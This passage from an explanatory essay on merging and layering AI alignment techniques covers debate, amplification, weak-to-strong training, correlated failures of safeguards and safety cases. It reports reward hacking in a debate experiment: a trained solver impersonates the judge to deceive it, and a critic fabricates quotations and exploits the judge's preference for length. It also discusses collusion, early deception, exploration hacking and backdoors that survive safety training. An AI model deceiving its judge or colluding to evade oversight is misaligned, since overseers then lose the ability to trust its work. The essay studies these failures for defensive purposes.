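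6. The developers adjust M using three signals. One is the reward for winning or losing. Another is an imitation loss, which measures how far M's own answers were from those of Amp(M). The last is a penalty for catastrophic behaviour, which comes from relaxed adversarial training.

Human time is scarce, so a sampling rule determines when consulting the person is worthwhile, and M answers alone the rest of the time.

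Hubinger listed three ways to combine the debate reward with the imitation loss, and they would probably behave differently:

- **A weighted sum.** The developers choose how much imitation error counts against debate reward. A large enough gain in debate can then outweigh a serious departure from what the person would have said.
- **A constraint.** M maximises its debate reward while keeping its performance at imitation above a fixed level. This prevents the trade, but someone has to choose the level, and M has no reason to do better than it requires.
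- **A single reward.** The imitation error becomes part of the reward itself. Reinforcement learning gives early actions credit for later results, so M might gain by steering the debate towards questions on which the person's answers are easy to predict.

The developers can also turn the procedure into pure amplification by gradually reducing the weight on the debate reward to zero, or into pure debate by reducing the weight on imitation instead. The stopping rule in step 4 has a similar effect on individual questions. If Amp(M) always accepts the opening argument, no opponent ever speaks and M learns by imitation alone. The longer the exchanges run, the closer the method comes to pure debate. Hubinger liked this feature because the method would use amplification where it works and switch to debate where it doesn't.

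However, the switch depends on Amp(M) detecting that an answer is inadequate. If the person and the model both accept a wrong answer, the exchange ends before an opponent can attack it, and catching such answers is the main reason to have a debate. Developers could reduce this risk by requiring a reply on a random sample of questions, whether or not the opening argument seemed good enough.

One reader pointed out that a weak model might never satisfy Amp(M), so the exchange might never stop. The reader also doubted that the reward would train the two sides to disagree. If the judge will accept the right answer, M gains by giving it on every turn, whichever side it is on. Agreeing is harmless when the shared answer is true, but Irving had raised the harder question of whether two debaters would also have an incentive to agree on a slightly wrong answer.

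Hubinger thought his procedure was about as likely to achieve outer alignment as pure imitation. It would also reward arguments that people would not have thought of and let the debaters use transparency tools against each other. He called its inner alignment "quite questionable" because it would depend on how good those tools were.

### A person between the model and the game

Rohin Shah objected that the procedure may lose the benefits of debate. The usual argument for debate is about its equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Training a model against itself in a game with one winner and one loser should lead to an equilibrium, so researchers can study that equilibrium rather than the details of training. But in Hubinger's procedure, a person makes the arguments with advice from M and isn't playing to win, so M's best advice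 depends on what the person does with it.

Shah illustrated this with rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose M advises a person who dislikes paper and plays rock instead a third of the times M recommends paper. For the person to play paper a third of the time, M has to recommend it half the time, because the person follows only two-thirds of that advice. The person plays rock in the remaining cases, which are a sixth of all moves, so M needs to recommend rock only another sixth of the time.

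| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's best advice | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| What the person plays | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The person now plays perfectly, but M's advice is skewed. M is being trained for later use without this person, and it would play poorly that way. An opponent who always chose scissors would win half the games and lose only a sixth. In a real debate, M might learn to exaggerate whatever its human partner tends to play down.

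The imitation loss makes matters worse, as Shah briefly noted. It trains M to recommend what the person played, which is each option a third of the time. But if M recommends paper a third of the time, the person plays it only two-ninths of the time, and M then learns to recommend it two-ninths of the time. The share falls by a third in every round. Imitation leaves the advice unchanged only when M never recommends paper, while the debate reward favors recommending paper half the time. Any weighting of the two produces a compromise that neither the argument for debate nor the argument for amplification covers.

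Shah suggested two possible defences. One was that a person whom developers trust enough for either method might not be a hindrance, since Amp(M) is supposed to be more capable than M. The other was that M might at least be good enough for Amp(M) to give true and useful arguments. Hubinger replied that this was basically his view. He mostly wanted the process to end as amplification, so a slightly different debate equilibrium did not worry him much. He also expected that M and Amp(M) would usually end up giving almost the same answers, and that developers could then recover the debate equilibrium by moving the weights towards debate.

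The first part of this reply is reasonable if debate is only a temporary aid. Even so, M spends part of its training under a reward whose best strategy nobody has worked out, and it may keep behaviors it learned during that time. The second part assumes away the problem in Shah's example, where M and Amp(M) agree only once M has stopped recommending paper. A capable M might correct its partner's biases instead of adapting to them, but Hubinger gave no reason to expect this.

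### Debate and weak-to-strong training

Most experiments on combined methods have joined other pairs. Several use weak-to-strong generalisation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. They trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one, which stood in for a human supervisor, and the strong model often outperformed the weaker one. This method should work well with scalable oversight, because scalable oversight is meant to improve the supervisor's answers and weak-to-strong training is meant to get more out of the answers available.

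An early attempt gave mixed results. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a small language model judge answers to school science questions, then trained a larger model on its judgements. When an assistant model supplied background knowledge, the small model's accuracy rose from 67.6% to 74.9%, and the larger model's from 82.6% to 84.8%. Combining the verdicts of 11 such runs raised the larger model's accuracy only slightly further, to 85.1%.

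Debate did slightly worse than no help. After three rounds, the small model scored 66.7% and the larger one 82.2%. In one case, the small model rejected the claim that organic chemistry is the chemistry of hydrogen when asked directly, but accepted it after reading a debate with arguments from both sides. Sang and colleagues blamed debaters that were poor at following instructions and transcripts that were too long for such a small judge.

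The researchers also found that a more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a more accurate student. In tests with older GPT-2 models, a combined teacher with 71.9% accuracy produced a student with 72.1%, while another with 71.4% produced a student with 72.7%. The less accurate teacher combined models trained on different samples of the data, and the researchers thought this diversity might explain the result. An improvement to one part of a merged method therefore needs to be tested on the final model as well as on the part itself.

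*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) got better results from debate. Two copies of a strong model with 14 billion parameters argued for opposite answers over three turns. Weak models with 7 billion parameters trained on the true answers, with the debate transcripts as extra context. The strong model then trained on the average of the weak models' predictions. The table shows accuracy on four sets of questions, and the last column is for a strong model that trained on the true answers.

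| Questions | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels from one weak model with debate | Strong model, labels from four weak models with different debates | Strong model, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes or no | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Common sense | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
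| Human preferences | 48.8% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

Lang and colleagues report these gains as the share of the gap between the first and last columns that a method recovers. On the science questions,

(92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0) = 76.5%,

compared with 44.1% for ordinary weak-to-strong training. This sounds like a bigger improvement than it is, because the whole gap is only 3.4 points. The measure is especially misleading for human preferences. There the method recovered 70% of the gap, but even the strong model with true answers was hardly better than a coin toss.

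A single weak model with debate transcripts improved the strong model by at most 0.2 points, so debate contributed little by itself. Four weak models that shared the same transcripts did only slightly better. Most of the gain appeared when each weak model saw different debates, and Lang and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the arguments was key. That is plausible, but they did not test four weak models that differed in some other way without debates. Their method also beat consultancy and market making, although these had only one turn of argument, compared with three for debate. Debates of more than three turns reduced accuracy because the models handled long transcripts badly.

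Later work has continued to combine weak supervisors. *EnsemW2S* (2025) merges their outputs one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But adding judges doesn't always help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges significantly more accurate and corrected many more of their beliefs than it reversed. Results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines, and panels of AI judges brought no overall gain. In panels of copies of one model, wrong positions seemed at least as persuasive as right ones, which fits the finding that a group of supervisors needs diversity to be useful.

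### Debate inside reinforcement learning

The best evidence that a merger can improve training comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) added debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes were in her favour, Alice earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. In the comparison method, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

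Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
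|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Reward from the true answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Debate is meant for tasks where nobody can measure accuracy, so developers would not know when to stop training before the model got worse.

The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, and in some runs told Bob to mislead the judge. Alice soon learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problems was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since a model that has acquired bad aims through training may not give them up as easily.

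A critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but a critique that short may not have room to explain a subtle error. They think players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026, accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment had already largely mastered its easier problems, and they think this is why Wells and the others weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

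Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it much easier to fool. Letting Alice answer Bob's critique brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. But Bob invented quotations from her solutions, and Alice responded with accusations in capital letters. Better final answers are therefore weak evidence that the arguments were honest.

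### Does each part's guarantee survive?

The first thing to check in any merger is whether the arguments for its parts still apply. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, provide a useful way to state them. They describe debate and several other methods as versions of one game, in which trusted verifiers question powerful but untrusted provers. The versions differ in how many players there are, how many rounds they play and who can send messages to whom. A version is valid if it meets two conditions:

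- When the claim is true, the verifier accepts it with a probability of at least 1 − ε₁.
- When the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with a probability of at least 1 − ε₂, whatever the prover does.

The two error rates, ε₁ and ε₂, must add up to less than 1. For Hubinger's merger, someone would have to show that both conditions hold when there is a person between M and the game. Hubinger did not attempt this.

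Small changes can break such a guarantee. Earlier work on a method in which the prover sends a single message showed that equilibria correspond to valid proofs, provided the players use only certain kinds of strategy. Hammond and Adam-Day show that without this restriction, reaching the equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof. Other changes let a method settle more problems. Their version with one prover and many rounds can settle the same class of problems as debate, PSPACE, and their version with two provers reaches the larger class NEXP. In the two-prover version, the verifier can send part of one prover's answer to the other on a separate channel and compare their answers.

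The mathematics experiment lost part of debate's theoretical advantage in the merger. In theory, a judge needs to check only the one step the debaters dispute. But Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. Even if Bob exposed a faulty step, Alice's answer could still be right, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem alone.

### Do the losses conflict?

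Before paying for training, developers would do well to work out on paper whether any one model could score perfectly on both measures. In Shah's game of rock-paper-scissors, none could. If the calculation is too hard, developers can train several models with different weights on the two losses and see whether improving one score lowers the other.

Conflicts can also arise between two roles that share a model. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the training of Alice and Bob stable, and they warn that the two may still interfere with each other's learning. Separate models would avoid this but need twice the memory. Replacing Bob with a critic that did not learn worked no better than having no critic. They also found that rewards override conflicting instructions. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more reward by attacking them,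 and by late in training he rarely conceded.

Holtman could combine three safety mechanisms in one agent because each changed a different part of its planning, although their settings still affected each other. The effects of merged training methods are rarely this separate, because every loss acts on the same weights.

### Does the whole beat the better part at equal cost?

Merged methods usually use more computing power or human time than their parts, and those extra resources could improve results without any merger. Lang and colleagues trained four weak models and ran separate debates for each, while the ordinary method trained one weak model and ran no debates. A fair comparison would give the best single method the same resources, perhaps as more human labels or a larger weak model. Kenton and colleagues' method also needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only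 half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems. Extra training is less likely to explain their result, however, because more training without Bob made Alice worse.

Sometimes one part of a method provides nearly all of the benefit with less compute. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no real difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique was almost as good as a full debate. But a rebuttal helped train Alice when the judge was very weak, so developers need to compare a single critique with a full debate using their own judge.

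The possible gain from a merger also depends on how often its parts make different mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) collected judgements from more than 420 people and, for each item, used whichever answer seemed more reliable, the human one or the AI's. This was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of items, so even perfect choices between them could have added at most 8.9 points. Developers can measure this limit with little effort before building anything, by running both methods on the same questions and counting those that only the weaker one gets right.

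A low score may also mean that the parts need adjusting to each other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that the assistance most helpful to human raters overall may not be the best for a particular subset of cases. If an AI system rates the cases it is sure about and leaves the rest to people, they see mainly hard cases and may need a different kind of help. A fair test would adjust the parts to work together and put equal effort into improving the best single method.

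## Layering proposals and estimating joint failure

Layering, or defence in depth, avoids the conflicts that arise when merged training methods change the same weights. For example, a family's holiday planner might learn from human ratings, while a separate program checks its bookings and the bank limits its spending. The family can repair or replace one of these safeguards without touching the others, and a disaster requires all of them to fail at once.

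Defence in depth is standard in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that AI needs it because no single technique is reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic. People make mistakes when they write safety code, and hardware breaks. In one experiment, several standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Foom, a publication that covered the paper, reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have said in safety documents that they intend to use defence in depth.

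### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail on the same occasions, they fail together 10% of the time, and using ten gives no more protection than using one. Dung and Mai use these two extremes to show that the value of layering depends almost entirely on how often the failures coincide.

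Most real cases are somewhere in between. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two layers fail, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent. Then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two layers that each fail 10% of the time, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the independent figure, to 1.9%. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second layer still reduces failures from 10% to 5.5%, but it helps much less than its own 10% failure rate suggests, because it misses 55% of the problems that get past the first layer.

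The correlation between two layers' failures can also be low when one layer is useless. Suppose one layer fails 10% of the time and a better one fails 1% of the time, but only when the worse one fails too. The worse layer then adds nothing, yet the correlation is only about 0.3, the highest possible with those failure rates. The share of one layer's failures that the other also misses is easier to interpret.

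Sometimes a single event defeats both layers, such as a power cut that disables two alarms. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats such common causes separately. If a common cause defeats both layers with probability c, and they otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then they fail together with probability c + (1 − c)q₁q₂. If q₁ and q₂ are each 1% and c is 0.1%, both layers fail about 0.11% of the time, and the common cause accounts for about ten of every eleven joint failures. Making one layer ten times more reliable would reduce joint failures by only about 8%.

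Nobody can confirm a failure rate as low as one in ten billion by testing. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, engineers need to see about 4,600 uses without a failure. For one in ten billion, they would need about 46 billion. Engineers usually try to avoid this problem by testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates, which assumes that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that experiments can't justify that assumption either at such low failure rates.

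### Why separately built layers fail together

Layers can fail together without any common cause in the ordinary sense. Suppose two people check a family's bookings and never speak to each other. 80% of the faults are easy to spot, such as a wrong date, and both checkers always find them. The rest are hard, such as an exclusion buried in an insurance policy, and each checker has a 50% chance of missing any one of these, whether or not the other finds it. Each checker therefore misses 10% of all faults. If their misses were independent across all faults, both would miss the same fault 1% of the time. But both miss a quarter of the hard faults, which is 5% of the total.

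Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed the general theory for computer programs. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of case x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs that different teams wrote separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the booking example, the average difficulty is 0.1 and the variance is 0.04, so the probability that both programs fail is 0.1² + 0.04 = 0.05. The variance is positive unless every case is equally hard, so completely isolating the teams doesn't make their programs fail independently. If one program fails, the case was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

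Assuming that failures are independent can greatly underestimate joint failure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which an average program fails on 0.58% of cases. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003% of cases. The actual figure is 0.37%, 110 times as high.

The result can be more favorable in a later model, presented in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which allows the two teams to use different methods. A case can then be hard for one team and easy for the other, and the variance is replaced by a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose half of all booking faults involve timetables and half involve insurance. If one checker misses a fifth of the timetable faults and no insurance faults, and the other does the reverse, each misses 10% of all faults,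 but they never miss the same one. Littlewood and colleagues cite one set of programs with a negative correlation but describe it as contrived. They expect correlations to be positive in practice, though lower than if both teams had used the same method.

These models assume that cases arrive at random, but a hostile AI system could look for cases that are hard for every layer. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an early argument for using many imperfect techniques, concedes that a powerful enough system might break them all at once, raising the correlation between their failures to 1. The paper responds that the system would not know exactly which protections it faced. This is somewhat reassuring for protections that developers keep secret, but less so for techniques that a model could have read about during training.

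### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote among the programs decides the output. Some systems already used pairs of programs in a similar way. The Airbus A310 had two for its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. Estimates of the benefit usually assumed that the programs would fail independently.

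Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports on 27 programs that students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote from one specification. The students were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It also had to produce 240 intermediate results, and an error in any of them counted as a failure.

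A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They thought the million cases were equivalent to about 20 years of real use.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 cases.

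Working at different universities did not prevent this, since the common faults the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both. Some were errors in geometry. Three points are in a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer with limited precision. In a questionnaire, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

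Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They also said that their own later experiment, which used a more rigorous process, had produced different results, with programs that rarely contained identical faults.

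The two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent, even though quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Finally, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to the critics' own, had also found that failures were not independent. The reply is strong on the narrow question of independence, but it does not show how large the effect would be for professional programmers or much bigger programs. The original paper had limited its conclusion to one application.

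The experiment's data also show a large benefit from using several versions, although people have often cited it as a reason not to use them at all. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have reduced the average to about one. Voting therefore prevented most failures, but assuming independence would have underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of about 40. Littlewood and colleagues add that these are averages, and that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

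Aircraft makers later disagreed about whether the benefit of separately developed software outweighed the drawbacks. Airbus used it in the A320 family, but the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and systems engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

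### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

AI has made it cheap to repeat such experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. In a million cases, there were 429 on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

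Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which two better ones could outvote. The improvement therefore reflects protection against an unusually bad program more than the benefit of combining several good ones.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. It compared the actual gain from having programs vote with the gain expected if they failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the expected gain, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs also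 failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a single program most needs a backup.

It is unclear whether more capable models will fail more independently of one another. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models differed more from other models in where they failed, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites earlier work in which errors became more correlated as capability rose. It also reports that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Both results are a problem for any plan in which one model writes code, another defends it and a third tests it, since all three may overlook the same flaw.

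In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a stack of seven safeguards for language models and could not show that any pair failed independently.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The program experiments made it possible to count failures case by case. AI safety researchers can't run a million trials, because many of the conditions that worry them have never occurred or would affect a whole generation of systems at once. Dung and Mai instead ask which techniques would be vulnerable to the same conditions. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they consider seven that could affect many techniques.

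Seven conditions could cause safety proposals to fail. The first is that developers cannot or will not accept the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance they give up to make a system safe. The second is that AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. The third is that models become deceptive early in training, and the fourth is that several AI systems collude. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad bad effects. In the original example, models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The sixth is that judging work turns out not to be much easier than doing it. The seventh is that models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways, perhaps by behaving well only in familiar situations.

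Dung and Mai apply these to seven techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the form of reward modelling that AI companies ordinarily use, and RLAIF uses AI feedback instead. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. The others are weak-to-strong training, debate, Scientist AI and amplification. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable.

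| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid safety tax | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme or sudden capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Early deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Collusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
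| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hard evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three techniques closest to current practice, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, share five failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have all of RLHF's weaknesses and are also vulnerable to collusion. A developer who adds either one to RLHF therefore gains no protection against the conditions that threaten RLHF. The added technique may still catch ordinary mistakes, but on this analysis it will probably not help in the situations that matter most.

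Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation. Debate does badly when judging is hard, because a person has to decide who won, but representation engineering does not depend on a judge. A model that becomes deceptive before anyone applies representation engineering might learn to fool it, but an honest opponent in a debate could expose the deception. Dung and Mai consider combining the two a potentially large opportunity.

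Recursive reward modelling is not among the seven. Its column would probably be much like RLAIF's, since it depends on AI helpers that could collude and on a task being easier to evaluate than to do.

### Where the table and the text disagree

The paper's discussion of individual techniques does not always match its table. The table marks amplification as not vulnerable to early deception or collusion, but according to the text, the AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both, which would give amplification four failure modes instead of two. The table marks extreme capabilities as unclear for Scientist AI, but the text treats them as a failure mode because even a superintelligent chatbot with no goals might manipulate people or help someone misuse it. The discussion describes representation engineering as vulnerable only to early deception, although the table and the detailed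 analysis both include dangerous generalisation.

Most of the conclusions still hold after these corrections. The five shared weaknesses of current techniques do not change, six of the seven techniques remain vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and debate and representation engineering still share just one failure mode. But the claim that Scientist AI and amplification have the fewest failure modes no longer holds. In the text, Scientist AI has two failure modes and a third that is unclear, representation engineering has two, and amplification has four. Even in the table, amplification only tied with representation engineering.

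Some of the entries are also open to question. The table lists debate as able to handle early deception because of proofs that honest debaters can win. Those proofs assume good play, which a deceptive model might prevent by exploration hacking. If so, debate and representation engineering would both be vulnerable to early deception, the weakness debate was supposed to cover. The case for pairing them therefore depends heavily on this one entry.

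Counting failure modes also treats them all as equally likely and equally harmful. Suppose two techniques share one failure mode that has a 20% chance of occurring, and that when it occurs, each technique fails half the time, independently of the other. They fail together 5% of the time. Two techniques that share five failure modes, each with a 1% chance of occurring and never at the same time, would fail together only 1.25% of the time under the same assumption. The table shows where to look for joint failures, but not how likely they are. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

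### Compatibility and cost

Two techniques with different weaknesses are useful together only if developers can run both. Dung and Mai say that RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering combine easily because they fit the usual process, in which a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and safety training comes afterwards. Debate and amplification instead assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour together. Scientist AI needs a new way of training, and it would take substantial research to find out whether it can fit into the usual process.

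Adapting a technique may change its failure modes. The table lists amplification as not vulnerable to emergent misalignment because the paper assumes that amplification doesn't use pretraining, where the problem seems to originate. It lists debate as vulnerable because the paper expects debaters to be pretrained models. If a company applied amplification to a pretrained model, which would be the easiest way to try it, amplification would probably be vulnerable too.

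Most of the seven techniques also change how developers train a model, so applying several to the same model is closer to merging them than to building separate barriers. Later training can weaken the effects of earlier training. A Scientist AI guardrail that checks another system's actions is more fully a layer, because it is a separate system that can keep working after the other goes wrong.

The safety tax is an unusual failure mode because it prevents people from using a technique at all. Dung and Mai think private AI companies are unlikely to accept a high tax for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI or amplification instead. They prefer Scientist AI because it does not require people to divide up every task and its performance has no obvious limit. They also want governments to make companies more willing and able to bear the tax.

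Layers also add to the tax through false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly block 5% of good bookings, and any one of them can stop a booking, together they block about 40% of good bookings. A family would soon switch some of the checks off, and the calculation of joint failure would no longer apply to their system.

### Choosing the next layer

The best layer to add is the one that catches the most of what the existing layers miss, which may not be the one that fails least often overall. Suppose the existing layers fail 10% of the time. One candidate fails only 8% of the time, but it misses 60% of the problems that get past the existing layers. Another fails 30% of the time, whether or not the existing layers have failed. Adding the first would reduce the overall failure rate to 6%, while adding the second would reduce it to 3%. An independent layer isn't always the better choice,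 though, because one that failed 70% of the time would only reduce the rate to 7%.

Developers can measure this by running each candidate on cases that got past the existing layers. For failures that have never happened, they have to reason about causes instead, and can start with Dung and Mai's analysis. The table below applies that analysis to a company that now relies on RLHF. Where the paper's text and its table disagree, the table below follows the text.

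| Possible next layer | RLHF's weaknesses that it would cover | Weaknesses that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF or weak-to-strong training | None | All five |
| Debate | Early deception | Extreme or sudden capabilities, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalisation |
| Representation engineering | Extreme or sudden capabilities, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation | Early deception, dangerous generalisation |
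| Amplification | Extreme or sudden capabilities, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation | Early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, dangerous generalisation | Extreme or sudden capabilities |

Representation engineering is the natural choice for such a company, since it covers as much as amplification and costs much less. The company would still need something to cover early deception and dangerous generalisation. Debate might cover early deception. A Scientist AI guardrail would cover both, if anyone can build one in time and at a price that companies will pay. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are also the only pair among the seven that share no failure mode, even if every unclear entry counts as a weakness.

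Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, and they think these are promising layers because they work so differently. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* similarly recommends that safety barriers for machinery differ in what they measure, the technology they use or their source of power. Sensors for flow, pressure or temperature can detect that a particle detector's cooling has failed, and a separate safety system can then cut the electricity. A company could likewise combine a check on a model's internal activity, a review of its finished work by another developer's model, and a limit that involves no AI. The family's bank limit, for example, doesn't separate good itineraries from bad ones, but it also doesn't depend on anything the planner learned in training.

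## Building one safety argument from many parts

After choosing its safeguards, a company still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. Besides failure rates for each safeguard, this decision requires an argument that the safeguards cover every way the system could do serious harm. Engineers in other industries make that argument in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles among the fields that use safety cases, and AI researchers have taken up the method since 2024.

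### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The main elements of one common notation for safety cases are claims, arguments, side-claims and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the holiday planner will not lose the family more than £500". An argument explains why other claims or evidence are enough to support it. One kind of argument divides a claim into parts, which here might be that the planner cannot spend more than £500 by card and that it cannot commit the family's money in any other way. Another kind replaces a claim with one that is easier to support. Both kinds usually need a side-claim explaining why the new claims cover everything important in the old one. Each line of argument ends in evidence, such as the bank's terms or the results of a trial in which the bank refused every large payment.

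A defeater is a possible fact that would undermine the argument. For example, the planner might accept terms that let a hotel send a bill after the stay, which would bypass the card limit. The people who write the case should list such possibilities and explain what they have done about each one.

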